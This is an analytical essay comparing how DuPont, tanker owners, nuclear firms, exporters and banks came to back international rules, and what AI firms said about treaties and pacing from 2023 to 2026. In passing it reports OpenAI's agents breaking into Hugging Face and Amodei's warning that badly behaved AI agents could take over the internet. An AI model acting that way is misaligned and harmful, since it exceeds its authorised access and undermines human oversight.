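In later testimony to Congress, DuPont repeated its claim that it had followed the science, and some of the record supports this. In September 1986 the company asked for the limit its scientists had recommended, and it announced its phase-out days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

Scientific findings seem to explain DuPont's 1988 decision to phase out CFCs better than its change of position in 1986. The environmental writer Peter Montague reported that a DuPont spokesman justified the 1986 change by citing findings that CFCs destroy ozone, along with the 40 percent drop in ozone over the South Pole. But in 1986 scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused that drop. The new element in the June review was the growth in CFC production, which the industry's own figures had shown for years. The review began only after the ozone hole had become a political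 issue.

The profit explanation starts from the fact that CFCs were a commodity with flat prices, while the substitutes would be specialty chemicals, hard to make and sold by a few companies at a much higher price. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the two main CFCs. Experts convened by the EPA estimated in 1987 that the substitutes would cost only 3 to 5 times as much to produce. With CFCs at $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, the substitutes would sell for roughly $6.50 to $17.50 and cost about $4 to $9 to make. The two estimates come from different people, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the margin.

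Customers could absorb such prices because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, and every competing manufacturer would have to pay more for it too. According to Dugoua, CFCs brought in only 2.2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1986, so a failed investment in substitutes would not have threatened the company.

But most of this was already true in 1981. Margins were weak, DuPont led the industry, and it had candidate substitutes. Manufacturers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and DuPont abandoned its candidates because no law required anyone to buy them. The prospect of profit depended on regulation, so it cannot by itself explain why DuPont began to expect regulation in 1986.

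Fear of American law fits the timing better. The threat had faded in 1981 and returned in the spring of 1986, just before the June review. DuPont's preference for a weak treaty over strict American rules, which the decision rule would predict, also supports this explanation. The weakness of this explanation is that the threat was partly a matter of belief. Steed and Fay thought strict regulation was inevitable, but they may have been wrong, since the same administration was still in office and Congress did not pass controls on the remaining uses until 1990.

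Like DuPont, ICI was a large CFC producer with the skills to develop substitutes, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the European producers had the same long-term interests as DuPont. But ICI, which had kept its aerosol sales and faced no threat of strict rules from its government, did not take the lead. This suggests that the threat of strict domestic rules and the earlier loss of sales influenced DuPont more in 1986 than the appeal of a new market.

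Patent expiry is the weakest of the four explanations. In one version, described by Andersen and colleagues, skeptics claimed that producers had invented the ozone problem to sell replacements for chemicals whose patents were running out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision. Their denial alone is weak evidence, but the dates support it. Companies had used CFCs commercially since 1928, according to Dugoua, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so protection for the basic chemicals would have ended decades before 1986. Patents on the new substitutes could be valuable, but that is part of the profit explanation.

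The most plausible account combines the other three. In this account, DuPont moved when it did because the ozone hole revived the threat of American law. It wanted an international rule because of its experience with the aerosol ban, and it could accept one because of the substitutes. The substitutes also help explain why DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA was asking for ten.

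DuPont's bet on substitutes earned less than the company had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to avoid cleaning them. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits on scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15 percent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to fluorine-based substitutes, DuPont's specialty. DuPont could not have known any of this in 1986, so it doesn't count against profit as a motive then.

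### A checklist with dates

DuPont's situation had seven features. The last column gives the lead time from the first public sign of each feature to the company's change of position in September 1986.

| Feature | First public sign | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | 1972: 19 companies form a joint research panel | About 14 years |
| Weak margins | Late 1970s: real prices stop rising after the loss of aerosol sales | 7 to 9 years |
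| A better-paying substitute in which the firm led | Late 1970s: producers announce research on substitutes | 7 to 9 years |
| Earlier loss from one-country rules | 1978: the US bans most CFC aerosols and most of Europe does not | About 8 years |
| A credible domestic threat | 1980: the EPA proposes controls on other uses; the threat fades in 1981 and returns in spring 1986 | About 6 years, or a few months from its return |
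| A visible event | May 1985: scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | 16 months |
| Assurance that rivals would be bound | March 1985: the Vienna Convention sets a framework without limits; binding terms follow in September 1987 | 18 months for the framework; the binding terms came a year after the turn |

Some of these dates are approximate. An outsider would have learned little from a year or two of flat prices, and the announcements about substitutes did not show that the substitutes would be profitable.

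At the end of 1980, an outsider using this list could have ticked the first five rows and predicted that DuPont was about to support a global limit. Instead, within a year or so, the company was cutting its research. The slow-moving features showed which company might change its position, but not when. The useful signs of timing were the ozone hole and the renewed threat of American law, which gave at most 16 months' warning.

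In September 1986, DuPont asked for a limit before it had any guarantee about its competitors. The only agreement in place was the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to research and general cooperation. DuPont bargained over its rivals' obligations later, during the negotiations. The last row is therefore evidence against the idea that a firm will wait for such a guarantee before it speaks up.

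## Other industries that came to support international rules

DuPont's change of position may have had a lot to do with the peculiarities of one chemical. Tanker owners, reactor builders, exporters and banks also came to accept or seek common international rules, and some of the five conditions were present in each case. American oil and coal companies also came under pressure in the 1990s, but most did not change position.

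### Oil tankers after the Torrey Canyon

On March 18, 1967, the Torrey Canyon, one of the first supertankers, ran aground off Cornwall. It broke up over the next 12 days and spilled its entire cargo of crude oil, which polluted the coasts of southwest England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. Spill victims then had poor prospects in court. Rares explains in *Ships that changed the law* that they had to find a court with jurisdiction and a legal basis for their claim, and that the shipowner could limit what it paid. Tanker owners therefore had little reason to want the law changed.

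After the spill, the British government asked the UN's maritime agency to consider new international law. Meanwhile, seven oil companies, including BP, Shell and Esso, drew up their own scheme, known as TOVALOP. The companies owned much of the oil shipped by sea and ran a large part of the tanker fleet. They completed the text on January 7, 1969, according to *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by ITOPF, the federation that tanker owners created to run the scheme. An owner whose tanker spilled oil would remove it or repay governments for reasonable cleanup costs, up to a limit based on the ship's size. Nobody had to prove that the owner was at fault. Within a year or so, the scheme covered 80 percent of the world's tanker tonnage.

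In November 1969 governments adopted the Civil Liability Convention, which made shipowners liable for oil pollution on terms similar to those of TOVALOP, the tanker owners' voluntary scheme, and required them to carry insurance. The owners treated TOVALOP as a stopgap until enough countries had ratified the convention. By 1977 the convention had replaced TOVALOP in 32 countries, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). Bessemer Clark's *The Future of TOVALOP* describes how the owners rewrote the scheme the following year to mirror the convention.

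The owners changed their minds within 22 months of the spill, but a recollection in *Pollution at Sea* suggests that the companies already had another motive. The writer heard the heads of BP's and Shell's tanker legal departments discuss a voluntary scheme over breakfast in Cape Town. They hoped it would persuade countries with exposed coastlines, such as South Africa, not to pass their own laws. The writer was sure that these discussions had begun before the Torrey Canyon ran aground. If this one person's memory is right, the companies were already worried about having to follow many national laws, and the spill made the problem urgent.

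The companies first responded with a voluntary commitment, TOVALOP, which was the cheaper option that the decision rule leaves out. They later accepted a treaty that governments were already working on, which is weaker evidence that they had changed their position than asking for a treaty would have been. Almost 11 months before the convention, an outsider could have learned from TOVALOP's text that owners would now accept liability without proof of fault.

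### Nuclear power and the cap on liability

The US government gave up its monopoly on nuclear power in 1954, but private companies were slow to invest. A single accident could have bankrupted a utility, or a manufacturer that supplied one faulty part. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that people generally asserted from the beginning that commercial nuclear power would require limits on liability. Congress provided them in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped damages at $560 million per accident, of which the government would pay up to $500 million.

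Much of the evidence that companies would otherwise have stayed away comes from people who favored the cap. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, says that many suppliers probably would not have taken part without it. A memo to President Ford in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974) called the threat of enormous claims "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" to the industry's growth. But Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the act, gives the same account of the companies' fears. That makes the account more believable, although companies seeking protection had an obvious reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

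Governments then wrote similar protection into two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 for Western Europe and the Vienna Convention of 1963 for the rest of the world. Both make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault and permit a cap on what it pays. They also direct all claims to the operator, so victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor. An American manufacturer selling reactors in Europe would have welcomed this, because a European court might otherwise have held it liable for unlimited damages.

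The nuclear companies did not reverse their position, because they had not opposed international rules. They had wanted liability protection since they were allowed into the business, and they did not need a disaster to persuade them. The Price-Anderson Act became law about five weeks before the fire at the Windscale reactor in England, the first serious accident at a Western reactor to attract wide public attention. Outsiders could have learned what the companies wanted from congressional hearings in 1956, four years before the Paris Convention.

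The nuclear treaties also limited the liability companies already faced, while leaving reactor safety rules mostly to national governments. Most proposals for AI would not offer firms a comparable benefit, since a treaty that added safety duties but left liability unchanged would not reduce their existing legal risk.

### Exporters and the ban on foreign bribes

After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. No other country had such a law. *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012) reports that roughly half the members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. In Gutterman's analysis, each exporter could win more contracts by bribing, but if they all bribed, the advantage disappeared and the bribes became more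 expensive. Two AI developers who would both prefer to pause are in the same position.

American business groups spent a decade trying to weaken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the U.S. ban on foreign bribery. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) cites a 1981 government survey in which more than 30 percent of respondents with foreign business blamed the ban for lost American sales. That year, an executive of the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand asked Congress to let the president suspend the ban. The Senate passed a much weaker version of the law, but opponents in the House blocked it. In 1988 Congress settled on modest changes and asked the president to negotiate an agreement through the OECD.

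From at least 1994, almost all the same business groups lobbied for that agreement. OECD members and several other countries signed it in December 1997. The following May, the chief executives of 35 companies, including Ingersoll-Rand and DuPont, urged the Senate to ratify it quickly.

The decision rule fits this change well. Once companies could not get rid of the national law, its probability was 1, and the only question was whether they would do better with a treaty than with the American law alone. Gutterman thinks repeal was impossible because no politician could publicly defend bribery after Watergate. Brewster agrees that public morality mattered but argues that it could not have saved the law if the executive branch had not kept it cheap for business by rarely enforcing it. American authorities brought 40 cases in the first two decades and 428 in the next two. Both explanations may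 be right. Weak enforcement could also explain why most companies took so long to ask for a treaty, since the law was costing them less than they claimed.

The companies' support was not enough to produce the treaty. American governments had been seeking one since the 1970s, but Britain, France and Germany initially resisted because they feared losing export contracts. They gave way after bribery scandals in Europe and new research on the damage corruption does to poor countries. The text describes equivalent measures in every member state as "an essential object and purpose of the Convention", but by 2014 well over half of the members had never prosecuted anyone for foreign bribery. American prosecutors themselves did much to equalize conditions by charging foreign companies, which paid seven of the ten largest penalties up to 2016. An AI treaty could be just as uneven in practice if some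 governments signed it but did little to enforce it.

### Banks and the Basel accord

When Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, the largest American banks were dangerously exposed. The nine largest had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The US government wanted to give more money to the International Monetary Fund, whose loans would help the debtors keep paying the banks. Congress agreed but wanted stricter capital rules in return.

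*Banking on the public* (Blom 2011) reports that American banks rejected even a mild plan from regulators that contained no formal capital standard. The banks also successfully challenged the regulators' authority to set capital levels, but this tipped Congress toward a strict law. That law, the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, set a capital standard for all American banks and directed the Federal Reserve to seek an international one.

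The Federal Reserve first approached other countries' supervisors in March 1984, without success. During 1986 it negotiated with the Bank of England, and banks in both countries encouraged the talks. The two sides published their plan in January 1987, in the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987). Other countries now had reason to worry that their banks might lose access to New York and London. American officials delayed licenses for several Japanese banks until Japan joined the talks. In July 1988, the central bank governors of the main industrial countries approved the Basel accord, which required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

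The Basel accord counts as non-binding international coordination because the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that wrote it, states in its charter that its decisions have no legal force. Governments then made the standard binding through their own rules, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. This weakens Basel as a predictor of support for an AI treaty, because the banks got a common standard without a treaty.

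The two accounts differ on what Congress did. Oatley writes that Congress made higher capital requirements at home depend on an international agreement. If so, a bank that wanted neither could have hoped that the talks would fail. In Blom's more detailed account, the domestic standard came first, which gave the banks a clear reason to want their competitors bound too. Blom's version seems more reliable, because the 1983 law was in place well before any agreement.

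American banks were also losing their lead. Their share of international banking fell from over a quarter in 1984 to under a fifth in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from 23 to 32 percent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's New Banking Bill*. Bankers had complained about Japanese competition earlier, but an outsider relying on these figures would have seen the drop only around the time of the talks with Britain.

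The 1988 Basel accord's common capital standard may not have helped Japanese banks' competitors much. Japanese negotiators won their banks the right to count 45 percent of unrealized gains on shares as capital. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) estimates that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32 percent from the accord, and finds no significant effect on shareholders of other banks. It concludes that the accord did not remove the Japanese banks' price advantage.

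### Oil and coal companies before Kyoto

Most American oil and coal companies opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, even though they had years of warning that governments might set limits. Governments signed a framework treaty on climate change in 1992 and agreed in 1995 to negotiate firmer limits for rich countries. Later that year, the UN's scientific panel on climate change found a discernible human influence on the climate. Many of the companies lobbied against binding limits through the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group founded in 1989. In October 1997, two months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, Exxon's chief executive argued against limits in a speech in Beijing.

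The companies had little reason to fear American law. President Clinton's proposed energy tax had failed in Congress in 1993. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would limit American emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol set no such limits, and Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. For an American oil company, a national rule was unlikely, and the treaty would leave out many foreign competitors. Under the decision rule, such a company should oppose the treaty.

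But these companies also differed from DuPont in other ways. CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business, whereas fossil fuels were most of theirs. They also had no substitute they could expect to sell at a higher price. Any of these differences might have been enough to keep them opposed.

Not every energy company took the same position. Enron, an American company that sold natural gas and hoped to trade emission permits, supported the Kyoto Protocol, which fits the idea that firms favor rules they can profit from. BP's position is harder to explain, because it sold much the same products as Exxon, yet its chief executive accepted the case for precautionary action on climate change in May 1997. One possible reason is that BP's home government, Britain, supported limits. BP's executives may also have judged the science or the politics differently.

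### How long the changes took

The intervals below run from the first clear sign of the main condition to the companies' change of position, where there was one.

| Industry | Earlier position | Main condition | Turn or nearest equivalent | Interval | Early public sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tankers | Content with weak liability rules | Incident, March 1967 | Own scheme, January 1969; treaty, November 1969 | 22 months; 32 months | Britain's request for new international law |
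| Nuclear power | Wanted protection from the start | Liability, 1954 | No turn; US law, 1957; Paris Convention, 1960 | 3 years; 6 years | Hearings in Congress, 1956 |
| Exporters | Tried to weaken the US law | A law that bound only American firms, 1977 | Support for a treaty, 1994 at the latest | Up to 17 years | Congress asks for OECD talks, 1988 |
| Banks | Opposed stricter capital rules | Strict US law, 1983 | Support for a common standard, by 1986 | About 3 years | The Federal Reserve's mandate, 1983 |
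| US oil and coal | Opposed binding limits | Climate negotiations, from 1992 | Most had not turned by December 1997 | None | Senate vote against one-sided limits, July 1997 |

The exporters' interval is 17 years if counted from the passage of the law, but only 6 if counted from 1988, when the campaign to weaken it had largely failed. The later date is probably a better guide to their motives, because until then they could still hope to escape the law at home.

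Exporters and banks both supported an international standard only after losing a fight in Congress. In both cases, the law that ended the fight also directed the executive branch to seek an international agreement. This public and fairly specific signal came about three years before banks changed their position and up to six years before exporters did. DuPont moved earlier in the process, when it expected a strict law but Congress had not passed one. A similar instruction in a federal AI law would be worth noticing, although it could also lead to something like Basel rather than a treaty.

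Corporate support also did not guarantee that the companies' own government would join. Five of the seven oil companies behind TOVALOP were American, yet the United States never joined the Civil Liability Convention. It also stayed out of the Paris and Vienna conventions.

None of these cases is a good test of whether falling margins lead firms to support international rules. The banks come closest, since Japanese competitors were undercutting them and putting pressure on their margins, but they faced a strict new law at the same time, and it is impossible to tell from this one case how much each contributed.

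### The trouble with picking cases by outcome

Apart from Kyoto, these cases were chosen because an international standard emerged and the industry ended up supporting or accepting it. They are therefore a poor guide to how often a given condition leads an industry to support international rules. Suppose 100 industries face the threat of a strict national law, and 10 of them come to support a treaty. Someone who studied only those 10 would find the threat in every case and might conclude that it was decisive, even though the other 90 faced it too and never came to support a treaty. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need a list of all the industries that faced the threat, including those that quietly defeated the law and rarely appear in histories of treaties.

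The intervals have a similar bias, because they cover only industries that eventually came to support international rules. Suppose five industries face the same condition, and three of them come to support rules after 2, 3 and 17 years. Their average wait is a little over 7 years. If the other two still have not done so after 30 years, the average for all five is already more than 16 years and still rising. The intervals in the table therefore probably make change look faster than it usually is.

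The nuclear industry shows that companies may welcome international rules without a serious accident, so an incident is not a necessary condition. The tanker owners show that an incident can lead first to a voluntary scheme. The cases also show how a condition could plausibly lead companies to support international rules. For example, they may back a common standard after a campaign at home fails. These few cases cannot show that any condition is sufficient, or how much each one contributed when several were present at once.

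The Kyoto case helps only a little, because the oil and coal companies differed from DuPont in so many ways. Comparisons within one industry, such as Exxon with BP or DuPont with ICI, are more useful. Because these companies had so much else in common, differences in home government, past losses and leadership become more plausible explanations.

It is also uncertain how far these cases apply to China. The competitors that American exporters and banks most wanted to bind were mostly from allied countries, and the United States could threaten to keep Japanese banks out of a market they badly wanted to enter. Chinese AI developers may have less to lose from exclusion, especially if they earn most of their money at home or give their models away.

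## What AI firms have said, 2023 to 2026

AI companies do not yet have a draft treaty to lobby over, so the main evidence of what they want is their leaders' writing and statements to legislators. These show what a company asks for and when its requests change. They are weaker evidence of what it would accept, because publishing an essay commits the company to little and a chief executive may be speaking only for himself. Specific requests that would burden the company therefore deserve more weight than general ones.

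### From licensing to light federal rules

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain capability level. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, as a precedent for international action. Six days later he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published their proposal for an inspection authority modeled on the IAEA. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also called for licensing that month.

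The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a commentary from the same week, points out that OpenAI's blog had used the word "superintelligence" only twice since 2015, both times in 2023. The commentator thought Altman was sincere, because he had argued for regulating such systems in 2015, when he had nothing at stake. But the proposal placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, because it exempted models below a significant capability threshold, so inspections would mostly affect systems the company had not yet built.

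A year later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on frontier AI. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

By 2025, companies were asking Washington for much lighter rules. When they advised the White House on its AI plan that March, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt developers from state laws, and Google also wanted federal law to override state rules for frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to build its own capacity to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls. In May, Altman, who had proposed a license two years earlier, told another Senate committee that requiring government approval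 before release would be disastrous for American leadership.

A firm that had wanted a treaty only to escape strict national law would behave this way, because the threat of such a law faded when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. But OpenAI would make the same requests if Altman still wanted an international regulator and had concluded that nobody in Washington would listen.

Anthropic put more emphasis on keeping China behind. Testifying for the company in December, Chhabra (2025) told senators that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the leading countries could shape the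 rules.

### OpenAI's international forum

OpenAI returned to the idea of an international body in June 2026. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organization should ultimately help coordinate leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. They wrote that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to keep up. They did not describe its legal powers or any duty it would place on OpenAI. In the same text, they listed an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals and wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

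Altman was more specific in the Financial Times on July 1. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and analyze the capabilities and risks of AI. The forum would make AI available to nations and companies that took part and followed the rules. He thought it could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs".

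Altman offered aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for the forum. Governments run aviation safety and the IAEA under treaties, but the Basel bank standards are not based on a treaty, so his forum could be set up with or without one.

Altman's forum could enforce its rules by shutting non-members out of the best American models, as the Montreal Protocol shut non-members out of the market for CFCs. The threat would matter least to China, which has its own models. OpenAI could not promise access on its own, because Washington can decide which foreigners use American models. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

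SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question because outsiders can barely see into the data centers where companies train models. It also cites Brookings Institution analysts who wanted the G7 governments to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Altman's forum is probably the closest any frontier AI firm came to binding international rules in 2026. It still counts as non-binding coordination because he left open whether governments would owe each other a duty to regulate their companies.

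Both texts appeared before mid-July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The break-in therefore cannot explain OpenAI's renewed interest in an international body.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic also asked for binding national law before the summer's incidents became public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that the company had earlier asked only for transparency rules because nobody could yet tell which risks a stricter law should target. He was now convinced that the risks were clear because of recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was skilled at finding security flaws.

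He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

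Amodei proposed an international coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to outsiders. Members would coordinate their safety rules, partly so that companies would face compatible standards. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and he hoped that the whole world eventually would. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so the coalition would not have the powers of an international regulator. But a country that depended on the coalition for chips might find it hard to refuse its standards.

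*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, objects that this is a closed group, while the dangers are global. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in both member and non-member states. Amodei would presumably answer that a coalition can start without China's consent. He also left open the possibility of stricter measures if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, though he thought it was too early to design those measures.

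### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories by July 28, including 267 who signed anonymously. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, so the statement had more support from management than most employee petitions do.

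According to the think tank IFP, the eventual signatories, who numbered more than 1,300, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, and it does not commit anyone to a treaty, though a treaty would need much the same groundwork. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

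The letter is also useful evidence because a company's leaders cannot easily dismiss pressure from a large group of employees. Amodei describes a similar pressure in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could spread voluntary commitments among American firms, which compete for the same researchers, but it would probably influence Chinese firms less.

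### September: national law first, China later

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to act before it adjourned and endorsed four California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

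Lehane promised that OpenAI would advocate common international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for that decision. A bar that required a company to stop would be a severe limit, but he did not say whether governments would bind themselves to enforce it. He also argued that the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad. OpenAI's policy agenda likewise supports a leading role for the US government in setting common international standards.

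Three days later, Amodei published a three-step plan for pacing frontier AI development. The first two steps were outside evaluators and coordination among democracies. A treaty would fall under the third, global cooperation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement could set a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He considered a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

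A mutual speed limit would be a binding international rule if the two governments put it in a treaty, so Amodei accepts the idea in principle, but with conditions. According to The Indian Express, he thinks the United States should not slow down on its own if Chinese laboratories can keep advancing, and he argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could make negotiated limits possible later. In the same essay, he warned that a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If both estimates are right, the more ambitious agreements could come years after the danger they are meant to prevent.

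In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes the reasoning behind these conditions. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because China could dominate them militarily if it got ahead. Bauschard replies that a better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers, so a small lead may not matter much. He also warns that a very large American lead could convince Beijing that its chance to act is running out, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to deter. Amodei has not shown that a wider lead would make China more willing to negotiate.

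On September 23, Altman and Amodei made their case to the UN Security Council. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member. In 2004, for example, it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could require states to regulate AI developers without a new treaty, although the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The reported calls for cooperation and global standards did not include a request for a binding resolution.

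### Measuring how capable a model is

A limit on AI development requires some way to measure how close a model is to the limit. On November 22, Pachocki published an essay that called for shared measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor AI systems, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. He suggested a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is:

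exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Suppose a model gives four successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was about as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has begun publishing its own figures. The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for a treaty. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki called it hard to compare between laboratories and admitted that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model more capable without changing its score. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. An inspector would need a common test text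 and access to the model.

### The two essays of November 30

Amodei's second essay on pacing and the essay by Altman and Brockman came out within hours of each other. The essays differ mainly on who would decide when a company must stop. Amodei would give that power to the American government, while Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on common standards.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes Amodei's five principles for American law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

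- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Every such company would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
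- Companies could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

These requests are stricter than Amodei's in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release but did not mention its training. His position on China barely changed. The three export bills he supports would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips, ban sales of its Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. OpenAI also supports the bills, according to The Business Times. Anthropic and OpenAI have backed specific legislation to restrain Chinese competitors, but neither has proposed a specific treaty provision to bind them.

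Anthropic also announced that it had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve the model's behavior, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company can reverse them.

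One of the steps is a shorter version of the waiting period, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its American competitors had to wait too, as economic theory predicts for a firm afraid of slowing down alone. But it may have chosen 14 days simply because it was trying the idea out.

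A national waiting period could eventually give American firms a stronger reason to want a treaty. Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every new generation by the full 90 days, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. A 12-month lead would last about six generations with a 60-day wait. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because companies could keep using older models for research and tighter export controls might slow Chinese developers too. Even so, a rule that binds only American firms would reduce their lead further over time.

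Altman and Brockman proposed that limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a company should have to show its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

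In their essay, Altman and Brockman treat other countries mainly as competitors with a growing stake in powerful AI. They want developers to keep competing "commercially and nationally" while agreeing on standards. As Diario TI points out, they do not give governments a specific role or say who would verify the limits and what would happen to a company that broke them. Coordination among companies alone, even across borders, is a form of voluntary commitment. It would become coordination between states only if governments joined.

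In a post about the essay, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI did not announce a new delay with the post. That week, thezvi was reviewing OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*.

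### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

The other American companies have mostly reacted to proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. After Amodei's September essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of these companies, disagreed. General support for the plan does not show which parts a company would accept, and in particular does not show that the three support an agreement with China, which the essay put last.

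Hassabis has gone further in his own remarks. In early 2025, he said he would like to see an international research center for advanced AI, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, and a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects, but he was not presenting a Google proposal. Google DeepMind also joined discussions of common standards at the G7 summit in June 2026. But the company has not slowed its releases much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and November 18.

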